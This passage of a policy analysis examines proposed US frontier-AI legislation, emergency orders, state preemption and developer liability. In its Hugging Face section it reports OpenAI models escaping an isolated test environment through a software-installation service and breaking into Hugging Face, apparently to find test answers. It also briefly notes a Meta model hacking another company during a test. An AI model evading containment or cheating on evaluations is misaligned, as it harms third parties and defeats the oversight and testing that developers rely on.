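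The bill would create two kinds of outside check. An auditor would check each year whether a large developer did what its plan promised, so a company with a weak plan could pass. For a very large developer, a licensed reviewer, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, would assess whether the plan and the safeguards are adequate. This reviewer would have access to staff and unredacted records, cover internal use of models as well as releases, and report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

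Under the bill, safeguards are "adequate" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The argument for this test is that a fixed limit on risk could keep a model off the market even if it would save far more lives than it endangered. But being good at testing safeguards doesn't make a reviewer good at forecasting a model's benefits, and a company could justify a substantial danger by predicting enormous benefits. It also doesn't matter under this test whether the people who bear the risk receive the benefits.

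The company chooses and pays its reviewer, which gives reviewers a reason to be lenient. The bill counters this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a license. If a reviewer approves safeguards that prove inadequate, the Under Secretary must revoke its license, unless the reviewer had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the company failed to carry out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether reviewers remain independent. The bill gives licensed reviewers, but not developers, broad immunity from lawsuits.

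A company that already qualified as very large would also have a year to hire a reviewer, starting when the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take on work. If the Commerce Department took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, the hiring deadline would fall about eighteen months after enactment at the earliest.

The bill would require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. A developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Large developers would also have to send a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These reports would give the government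 information about unreleased models that it now gets only if a company volunteers it.

Companies that break the reporting or audit duties could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. Companies in the top tier have averaged at least $4.6 million a day in revenue over the past three years, so the maximum fine for one violation could take more than a fifth of the smallest company's daily revenue. It would matter much less to a company with ten or twenty times the revenue. Anthropic's June proposal, which tied penalties to global revenue, would avoid this disparity.

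The July bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower provisions. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees would have no way to report violations of the new rules. The bill does let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as a model escaping, but this would not help an employee who saw a colleague mislead an auditor.

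### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

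The procedure has several stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and normally gives the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can act at once and explain why in writing.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing inside the department. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
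4. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.
5. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must handle the case quickly.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by renaming the model.

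Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. That could happen soon after the 10-day window for requesting a hearing if the company didn't request one, or as late as day 45. Sacks says the industry releases new models every two months, so 45 days is a long time to wait for judicial review, particularly if the Secretary is wrong. But if a judge could suspend the order immediately, a dangerous model might be released before anyone had examined the evidence.

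The bill would also limit the government's power by making emergency orders the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June, Anthropic could have sued over the export controls that led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, if it could show that officials had acted substantially because of such a risk. Officials might have avoided this limit by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals. But developers would still have had a set procedure, which they lacked that summer.

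A Secretary who opposed regulation could decline to use the power. A reviewer who discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary only has to consider the referral. The bill requires reports to Congress on the orders the Secretary issues, but not on referrals that don't lead to an order.

The bill's reporting duties cover more incidents than its emergency power. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The bill would probably have made OpenAI report this within 72 hours as a loss of control, but the Secretary couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop using the model unless officials expected mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, responded in August by seeking new language on containing models (Kelley,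 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The July bill relies on recommendations for a weakness that is serious but not an emergency. The company must reply within 14 days and say what it has done or plans to do. The reviewer then gives the Under Secretary an opinion on whether this is enough. The Under Secretary can demand another assessment but has no clear power to demand the repair. If the company has also broken its own safety plan, the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the plan. A company that follows its plan is therefore less exposed to enforcement, even if the plan is inadequate.

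### What would happen to state law

The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. The sponsors say they are targeting closely related laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

The preemption covers fewer subjects than the June draft's ban on state laws about AI development, but it doesn't expire after three years. It is also much narrower than the framework's advice that states not regulate AI development at all. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, and write rules specifically to protect minors from AI. The exception for minors removes the doubt about child-safety laws created by the framework's phrase "generally applicable".

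The word "new" could cause a dispute. If it means adopted after the federal law, California could keep enforcing SB 53, which the sponsors clearly don't intend. The clause barring states from requiring incident reports may also be broader than the federal duties that replace those requirements, because it covers safety incidents involving any "AI model". As written, a state couldn't require such reports even from the developer of a smaller model that the federal bill doesn't regulate.

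In return, state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers for breaking the federal rules, although a suit by the US Attorney General over the same violations would take priority. These state suits would matter if a federal administration had little interest in enforcing the rules.

### The revisions of 19 November

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill would place oversight in an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and add corrective orders. These orders would fill the main gap in the July version by letting the government require developers to fix a weakness before it becomes an emergency.

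She also reversed preemption, so that the federal rules would be a minimum and states could keep stronger ones. Companies would then have to follow the strictest state's rules as well as the federal ones, so the revision gives up most of the uniformity that the White House and the industry want from a federal law. But it protects the public better if the federal rules prove weak or go unenforced. In June, Republican support had depended on preemption. Trahan's revision came two weeks after the midterm elections, which probably made her less willing to accept that condition.

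The same day, Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The outline, described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), would require safety plans, incident reports and outside checks for frontier companies. It also includes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

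Maloy, a Republican, backs federal safety rules without demanding preemption. She said the bill would let "Utah and other states" set their own safeguards. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the wording.

### The Senate talks and the testing bills

In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, commerce committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have led negotiations on a bill for the most advanced models. The public knows its terms mainly from aides and a lobbyist who spoke to Reuters. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays the main ones:

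- Developers would have a duty of care, which would oblige them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe.
- A company could challenge that decision in federal court.
- Federal law would override state AI laws.

The negotiators had published no text by 14 September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic biological and nuclear threats. That scope may be narrower than that of the House bills, which also cover cyberattacks and loss of control.

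If the Senate bill let officials block a model before release without finding an imminent danger, it would give them more power than the FRONTIER Act would. It would also come closest to the "FDA for AI" that Sacks opposes. Two Republican leaders were discussing the bill, which shows how far some of the party had moved since March.

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for mandatory standards set by "the government, not AI companies", compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further. The July FRONTIER Act meets the request for audits but not the request to let states go further. Whether it meets the request for standards would depend on how strict the Under Secretary was.

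Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent licensing body in 2023. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from September 2025, would instead create a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit their models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has scientists and secure facilities that a new agency would lack. Under the bill text on Congress.wiki, it would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that recommends standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has also proposed a testing bill.

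### Would these bills go against the framework?

The White House advised Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". The June draft fits that advice best, because the center it focuses on would mainly test models and write voluntary standards. However, the duties it places on companies go beyond the light regulation the White House prefers.

The July FRONTIER Act is harder to classify, but I think it would create the kind of new AI regulator the White House meant to rule out. The Under Secretary would be a new official with the power to issue binding regulations that apply only to AI. Supporters could say that an under secretary who answers to the Secretary is not a new agency, and that the Commerce Department is an existing body with expertise, since it already houses the testing center.

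The Office of AI Security in Trahan's revision would make it even harder to argue that Congress had created nothing new. Her approach to state law would also contradict the framework's advice on preemption.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give an existing department more power and leave permanent rules for later, so it arguably respects the wording of the March clause. But it would make companies wait for a government test before release, which is what Sacks and Krishnan most wanted to prevent. The Senate bill could do the same if it gave the blocking power to the Commerce Department.

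### The new Congress and the president's veto

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it hasn't enacted lapses. The sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will get a new number and start again in committee. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers, so Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will lose the commerce committee chair. Democrats will decide which AI bills get hearings and votes, which favors bills that leave stronger state laws in place.

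The bills will still need Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Some Republicans are interested. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of the 26 founding members of a House AI safety caucus formed on 19 November are Republicans. She considers that notable given the White House's "steadfast opposition to regulating AI". But seven House Republicans are far from enough to override a veto.

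Trump also wants a law that overrides state AI rules, which only Congress can pass. The July FRONTIER Act included part of that in exchange for a federal regulator. The November proposals would create a regulator and leave the states free to go further, so he would have little reason to sign them unless another serious incident made it hard to refuse. Democrats could restore some preemption to win his signature, but they would then lose the support of some groups that signed the September letter.

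## What would the liability clauses protect developers from?

The framework's two liability clauses concern what happens after a model has contributed to harm and a state or a victim wants the developer to pay. The bills for a federal AI office, by contrast, are mainly about preventing disasters.

The clause on third parties could be read narrowly, as sparing developers only some state fines, or broadly, as blocking almost any state-law claim that involves someone else's crime, even if the developer knew about the crime and could have stopped it. Neither reading would protect a developer whose own agent broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

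### The wording of the third-party clause

The White House doesn't want states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", but it defines none of those terms.

A state fine on a developer is a penalty in the ordinary sense of the word, but damages that a court orders the developer to pay for a scam victim's losses arguably aren't, because their purpose is to compensate the victim. Punitive damages are harder to classify because they go to a private plaintiff but are meant to punish.

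Congress avoided this problem in 2005, when it protected gun makers from lawsuits over the criminal misuse of guns. That statute, as quoted in USLegal's *Qualified Civil Liability Action Law and Legal Definition*, lists damages, punitive damages, restitution, fines and penalties separately, which suggests that Congress did not expect "penalties" to cover the rest.

Some read the AI clause more broadly. Mushahwar, Wagner and Kaletka (2026) write in *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* that it would preempt private civil litigation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) likewise says that the framework would shield developers from lawsuits. There is some precedent for treating damages as state regulation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked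 injury suits. But "penalize" is narrower than "requirements", so a court could easily distinguish the two.

A "third party" is usually anyone outside the dispute between plaintiff and defendant. If a scam victim sues a developer, the scammer is a third party, whether he used the developer's own app or a product that another business built on the developer's model. That business, the deployer, can be a third party too. On Consumer Finance Monitor's podcast *The White House AI Framework* (2026), privacy lawyer Gregory Szewczyk sees the clause as aimed at parts of Colorado's AI Act. The clause would not affect the act's rules on discrimination by a developer's customers unless "third party" included deployers.

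It is also unclear who counts as an AI developer. OpenAI both trains models and runs ChatGPT, and the White House does not say whether such a company would keep its protection when it acts as a deployer. If it did, two companies could offer identical chatbots and only the one that had trained its own model would be protected.

The word "unlawful" leaves out conduct that is harmful but legal, such as using a chatbot to write cruel messages to a former classmate. The gun statute defines "unlawful misuse" as conduct that violates a statute, ordinance or regulation, according to Justia's *2009 US Code* (2009). If Congress copied that definition, it would usually exclude a user who was merely careless or who broke a company's terms of service. A developer would then have a defense when a customer caused a loss by fraud but not when the same loss came from an honest mistake. An argument for this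 distinction is that a criminal's deliberate choice reduces the developer's share of the blame. But the result is odd if the developer could have foreseen the fraud more easily than the mistake.

The most important omission is any test of what the developer knew, so a company that had received hundreds of complaints about one customer and kept serving him would get the same protection as one that had no warning. On the same podcast, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that existing law often already protects companies from liability for what others do with their products. The main exception he mentioned is when a negligently designed product leads to foreseeable harm. If he is right, careful developers already have a fairly good defense, and a broad shield would add the most protection for careless ones.

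The protection would help careful developers in one respect, because even a lawsuit that fails is expensive to defend. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, another guest, said that liability for how third parties use a system can have large indirect effects on small companies. A start-up might settle a weak claim or avoid a useful product. That is a reason to let courts dismiss weak claims early, but not to give immunity to a developer that ignored clear warnings.

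### The conflict with general state laws

The exception for "laws of general applicability" names developers as well as users, so it must cover more than prosecuting people who misuse models.

The exception and the third-party clause often don't conflict. Stout gave the example of a complaint that Anthropic had quietly limited its subscribers' access to computing-intensive models. If that broke a promise to customers, a state could act under its ordinary law against deceptive practices. The developer would be answering for its own conduct, with no third party involved.

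The exception for general laws conflicts with the third-party clause when such a law makes one party liable for helping another do wrong. Suppose a developer keeps supplying cloned voices to a customer it knows is a scammer, and the state attorney general seeks a fine under a consumer protection statute that applies to every business. The exception would allow the case, but the third-party clause would forbid it because the fine results from the customer's fraud.

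If Congress let the exception prevail, the third-party clause would block only laws that single out AI. That would make the clause largely redundant, since the White House already wants to preempt AI laws that impose undue burdens. If Congress instead let the third-party clause prevail, perhaps on the principle that a specific rule overrides a general one, states could use general laws against developers only for the developers' own wrongs. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026) concludes that the framework would not give developers full immunity but leaves the extent of their protection unclear.

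Private lawsuits may fall outside both provisions. The exception concerns the states' power to "enforce" laws, and a victim who sues for compensation isn't a state enforcing a law. If damages aren't a penalty either, the victim could sue while the attorney general could not. This fairly literal reading would produce a strange outcome for an administration that worries about excessive litigation.

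Some laws are also worded generally but in practice apply mainly to AI. Bullock's example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers' voices from imitation without singling out AI. Hardly any other technology can copy a voice as well as AI can, so he thought Congress could still treat the act as an undue burden on AI.

On the narrow reading, states could not fine or prosecute a developer under an AI-specific law merely because someone else broke the law with its model. General laws would still apply, and private parties could still sue. On the broad reading, states could not impose any cost on a developer under any law, including damages, if a third party's unlawful act contributed to the harm.

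### Four cases

| Case | Did a third party break the law? | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning scam | Yes | Blocks fines under AI-specific laws | Blocks the victim's suit as well |
| Teenager's self-harm | Usually not | No protection | Might protect the model's developer if a separate deployer broke the law |
| Attack with a modified model | Yes | Blocks fines under AI-specific laws | Blocks most claims if the copy still counts as the developer's model |
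| Hugging Face intrusion | No | No protection | No protection |

#### A voice-cloning scam

Suppose scammers copy a man's voice from an online video, phone his grandmother and persuade her to send $9,000 for bail. She later learns that the developer of the voice tool had ignored repeated reports of similar scams. On the narrow reading, she could still sue the developer, and the state could use its general consumer law against it. On the broad reading, she and the state could pursue only the scammers.

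On the day of the release, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called the third-party clause a "MASSIVE red flag". *Quick React* (Winters, 2026) argues that holding developers responsible is one of the only ways to enforce the law against AI-driven scams, deepfakes and other crimes. That claim is too strong if the narrow reading is correct, and even under the broad reading states could still prosecute the criminals. But scammers often work from abroad under false names, and the developer may be the only company the grandmother can find that could both repay her and stop the next call.

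The White House also asks Congress to strengthen law enforcement against impersonation scams. Winters welcomes that but says the administration has so far cut and hampered the agencies that would do the work. The White House also suggests a federal law against unauthorized digital replicas of a person's voice. As described, that law would protect the man whose voice the criminals copied but might not help his grandmother.

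#### A teenager and a chatbot

Suppose a teenager harms himself after months of conversations with a companion chatbot, and his family sues the company that both trained the model and ran the service. The user is the victim, and self-harm is generally not a crime in the United States. Since no third party acted unlawfully, the clause shouldn't apply on either reading. The company might argue that the teenager lied about his age to get an account, but breaking a company's terms isn't the same as breaking a statute.

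The answer could change if two companies were involved. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have protocols for users in crisis. If a start-up ran a chatbot on another company's model and ignored that law, it would be a third party acting unlawfully. On the broad reading, the model's developer could then claim protection, even if it had trained the model to keep distressed users talking. The family's rights against the developer would depend on whether the developer ran the chatbot itself or sold a start-up access to the model.

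In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tran (2026) objects that the White House assumes a clear line between a product's design and a user's conduct, when a chatbot's replies depend on both. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where a teenager had taken his own life after months of harmful conversations, the plaintiffs argued that the chatbot was defectively designed. Tran considers the case unusually stark and expects later ones to be harder to classify.

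She thinks state legislatures would feel the effect before courts did. A specific duty, such as SB 243's crisis protocol, would probably survive, because the operator either has a protocol or doesn't. A duty to monitor users continuously and adapt the safeguards would be easier for a developer to attack as punishment for what users did. Legislators might therefore avoid broad duties.

Her objection is most convincing for laws about users who hurt other people. If a state fined a developer for failing to notice that a user was planning an assault, the developer could argue that the state was penalizing it for the assault. The state would reply that it was penalizing the failure to monitor, and the framework gives no way to decide between these arguments. In self-harm cases, the greater danger to SB 243 is that it applies only to chatbots and so may not count as "generally applicable". Bullock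 reads those words as a deliberate signal that the White House wants to preempt state laws on AI and children.

#### An attack with a modified model

A developer can't withdraw a downloadable model or see who is using it. Suppose an attacker downloads one, removes its safeguards and uses it to break into a hospital's network. The attacker has clearly committed a crime, so the broad reading would protect the developer as long as the altered copy still counted as one of "their models".

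If the copy did not count as the developer's model, the developer would lose the shield but could instead argue that the attacker had turned the model into something else. A statute would need to say how much change makes a model new. The June draft of the Great American AI Act already defines a "material modification", according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

Another problem is that someone might remove a model's safeguards, publish the result and leave the attack to others. That person could claim to be an AI developer too, and the broad reading would protect him from state claims over the attack. The U.S. Code defines a protected gun manufacturer more narrowly, as one with a federal license, so a person who makes guns without one can't use the manufacturer's defense.

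There is still a good argument for protecting those who release open models in good faith. Defenders as well as attackers use these models, and Hugging Face relied on one during the July intrusion. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the safety filters blocked them, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. They switched to an open model they could run themselves. If developers were liable for every crime committed with a modified copy, fewer companies would publish open models. But developers decide whether to release a model, and on the broad reading no state could hold them responsible for releasing one recklessly.

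#### The Hugging Face intrusion

In early July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) says it left off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking so that it could measure their full ability. It ran the test in an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service for installing software.

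*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that on 9 July the models found a flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. They carried out roughly 17,000 actions in less than two days.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, reported it to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the public models on its site. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as responsible.

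The third-party clause wouldn't protect OpenAI on either reading. OpenAI built the models, designed the test and turned off the safeguards, and nobody outside the company misused anything. OpenAI could hardly call the model a third party, since a model isn't a legal person.

The clause would restrain only the states, and the most obvious statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is federal. It makes breaking into computers a crime and lets victims sue for their losses. One provision applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Cohen and colleagues argue that it could be reckless to run a highly capable hacking model without safeguards and with any link to outside networks.

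The word "intentionally" is harder to apply. OpenAI wanted its models to hack, but only inside the test. Alston & Bird (2026) observe that a human who knowingly did the same thing would have committed a crime, but that the question is more complex for an autonomous agent. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program had spread across university and military computers without further direction from him. The comparison is limited because Morris released his program onto a network on purpose, while OpenAI was trying to keep its models off one.

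A claim under state law would more likely rest on negligence, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. OpenAI could try to rely on the framework's separate advice that states should not regulate AI development. If Congress followed that advice, AI-specific state rules on containing models during tests would be at serious risk of preemption, but general laws on negligence and computer crime should survive.

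Cases involving contractors are slightly less clear. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and blamed Irregular, an outside firm that had mistakenly given the model internet access. Irregular is a third party in the ordinary sense, but a configuration error isn't necessarily unlawful conduct, so the clause would probably not protect Meta even here.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said that he does not plan to sue and sees no malicious intent by OpenAI. He also fears attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable for them. Without a suit or a prosecution, no court will rule on who is accountable in this case.

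### The child-safety clause

The framework's other liability clause cautions against ambiguous content standards and open-ended liability in federal child-safety law. It wouldn't take away anyone's right to sue.

A content standard is ambiguous if a company can't tell beforehand which material it covers. For example, a law might forbid chatbots from giving minors "harmful" advice about food. A reply that encouraged starvation would clearly break it, but the company wouldn't know whether a reply about fasting for Ramadan did until a court decided. If every family could sue for unlimited damages over such replies, a cautious lawyer would tell the company to avoid the subject.

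Fear of liability can lead companies to remove useful speech along with the harmful kind. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes this argument about websites that host other people's posts (EFF 2023). YouTube users uploaded 500 hours of video every minute in 2022, far too much for people to check before publication, and automated filters often remove lawful material. A chatbot company can't check every reply either. It can train its model to refuse sensitive questions, but a teenager who wanted to understand his depression would then go without an answer, and he is unlikely to sue over the refusal.

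The analogy is imperfect because a developer shapes its model's replies, while a website only receives videos from strangers. Better training might let a chatbot discuss depression without encouraging self-harm, and some pressure from lawsuits could give developers a reason to do that training.

Critics suspect the White House is more interested in protecting companies from lawsuits than in protecting speech. EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026) says the proposals for children focus more on limiting companies' obligations than on addressing harm. The phrase "open-ended liability" could describe almost any duty of care, because such duties are broad. Legislators use them partly because they can't list every danger in advance. A rule that required a crisis hotline message would be clear, but it wouldn't cover a chatbot that displayed the message and then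 urged the child not to call.

The White House doesn't follow its own advice well, because the safety features it recommends for minors need only "reduce the risks" by an unspecified amount. Winters calls this a "squishy standard" that would let companies keep choosing how to protect children. Mushahwar and colleagues expect the vagueness to cause more litigation, because courts would have to decide after an injury which safeguards had been reasonable.

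The clause would allow Congress to meet both concerns by writing specific duties and letting families sue over breaches, perhaps with a limit on damages.

### Comparison with Section 230

Cooper and colleagues compare the possible liability shield for AI developers to two existing laws, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act and the statute that limits gun makers' liability. Both laws are more precise than the framework.

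*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, which Congress passed in 1996, provides that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from another content provider. If a user posts a lie about a neighbor on a social network, the neighbor can sue the user but generally not the network. The protection doesn't depend on whether the user broke a law, and it applies to many federal claims as well as state ones. It doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property, and Congress has added an exception for sex trafficking.

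The protection ends when a service helps create the material, because the U.S. Code defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. This is a serious problem for AI companies, because a chatbot composes its own replies. A developer could say the user's prompt produced the text, but the user rarely chooses the words.

Tran wrote in April 2026 that no company had yet seriously raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, the company relied on ordinary defamation law and won. Tran suggests that AI companies would rather not risk a ruling that removes Section 230's protection. The third-party clause would let them avoid the question of whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text in many cases, because the clause applies to a third party's conduct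 no matter who composed the text.

A drafter could borrow Section 230's focus on who contributed to the harm. A developer might keep its protection when a criminal supplied the plan and the model only did a routine task, such as translating a letter, but lose it when the model supplied the dangerous part. Courts would still have to decide what counts as routine. Section 230 also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. A similar rule for AI could prevent plaintiffs from using a developer's attempted safeguard as evidence against it, so that developers wouldn't be safer adding no safeguards.

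### Comparison with the gun makers' statute

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 is closer to the third-party clause because it also deals with crimes committed using a product. Its stated purpose is to block suits over harm "solely caused by" other people's criminal or unlawful misuse, when the gun "functioned as designed and intended." It applies in state and federal courts and required judges to dismiss suits already pending.

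The act has several exceptions. Among other things, a victim can still sue:

- a seller that supplied a gun to someone it knew, or should have known, was likely to misuse it and injure people;
- a maker or seller that "knowingly violated" a law on the sale or marketing of guns and thereby caused the harm;
- a maker or seller over certain defects in the design or manufacture of a gun, but not if someone fired it in a deliberate criminal act;
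- a maker or seller that broke a contract or warranty.

The Supreme Court interpreted the exception for knowing violations in June 2025, when it unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson and other American gun companies, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico said the companies had knowingly helped dealers sell guns to traffickers. The justices found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers criminally aided those sales, CBS News reports. A plaintiff with better evidence could still use the exception, according to Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*.

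The argument has continued even with a detailed statute in place. In June 2026, a Senate discussion draft from Senator Curtis' office, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), proposed tightening the definitions and having courts dismiss more pending suits.

Drafters of an AI law could copy the list of remedies to settle whether the shield covers damages, and the definition of unlawful misuse to settle what happens when harmful conduct is legal. The words "solely caused by" would also help, because a developer whose carelessness contributed to a scam would have a weaker claim to protection. "Functioned as designed" is less useful for AI. Developers train general-purpose models to follow a huge range of instructions, so it is hard to say whether a model that writes a convincing phishing email has malfunctioned.

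The exception for design defects would be a poor one to copy unchanged, because it does not apply when the user deliberately commits a crime. In those cases, a developer could leave out basic safeguards and still avoid a design claim.

The exception for sellers who should have foreseen misuse is well suited to models that developers run on their own servers. A gun maker loses control of a gun when it sells it, but these developers handle every request a user makes, so they can notice suspicious use and close the account. Congress could therefore withdraw the protection from a developer that kept serving a customer after clear warnings. A downloadable model is more like a gun, so the rule would have to focus on what the developer knew when it released the model.

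If Congress wanted only the narrow reading, it could bar states from fining or prosecuting a developer under an AI-specific law solely because someone else committed a crime with its model. It could then state that other claims survive. The June draft of the Great American AI Act already has similar language. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims, and generally applicable laws.

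## How do courts now treat a developer whose model is involved in harm?

Congress has not passed a liability shield for AI developers, so American courts judge them mostly under ordinary state injury law. In the most important ruling so far, a federal judge in Florida let a mother argue in May 2025 that a chatbot app was a defective product. The parties settled before a jury or an appeals court could consider the question. Many of the newer suits concern users who hurt other people. The 2026 orders described below settle procedural questions in those suits and do not decide who should pay.

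### Negligence and product liability

A person who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by being less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates, such as an injury. A family could show that a developer tested its model carelessly and still lose if their son would have died anyway.

Under product liability law in most states, a maker can be strictly liable, which means it must pay for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care. A design is defective under one common test if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under another if its risks outweigh its benefits. In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the second test requires the maker to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. That would help people who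 sue AI developers, because the developers have the training records and test results. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger that it knew of or could have discovered.

### When someone else commits a crime

If a chatbot user attacks somebody, the developer will argue that the attacker caused the harm. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the developer's conduct contributed to the harm, usually by showing that the harm would not have happened otherwise. The plaintiff must also show that the connection is close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. An unforeseeable crime by another person can break that connection, in which case lawyers call it a superseding cause.

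A foreseeable crime usually doesn't break the chain of causation. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a crime does not end a defendant's liability if the likelihood of that crime was part of what made the defendant careless. Suppose a landlord ignores a broken front door after three burglaries, and an intruder then assaults a tenant. The landlord can still be liable, because the risk of intruders was the reason to repair the door. A jury may also assign some of the blame to the criminal.

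The plaintiff also has to show that the developer owed a duty, which can depend on what the developer allegedly did wrong. Companies generally owe a duty not to create unreasonable risks for others, so a plaintiff who says a chatbot encouraged an attack relies on a familiar principle. But people generally have no duty to prevent a stranger's crime or report it to the police. A plaintiff who says the developer should have called the police needs an exception to that rule.

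The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case in which a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. According to Lawfare, 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, and another 17 let therapists disclose threats but don't require them to.

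### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. According to The Dispatch, her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

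The company argued that its software, unlike tangible goods, was not a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Older cases give this argument some support. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two mushroom hunters who had trusted a mistaken encyclopedia and needed liver transplants. The judges thought that product liability law suited physical objects, not the ideas in a book. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer resembles the encyclopedia, but it also resembles a machine because its maker decides how it should behave and can test whether it does.

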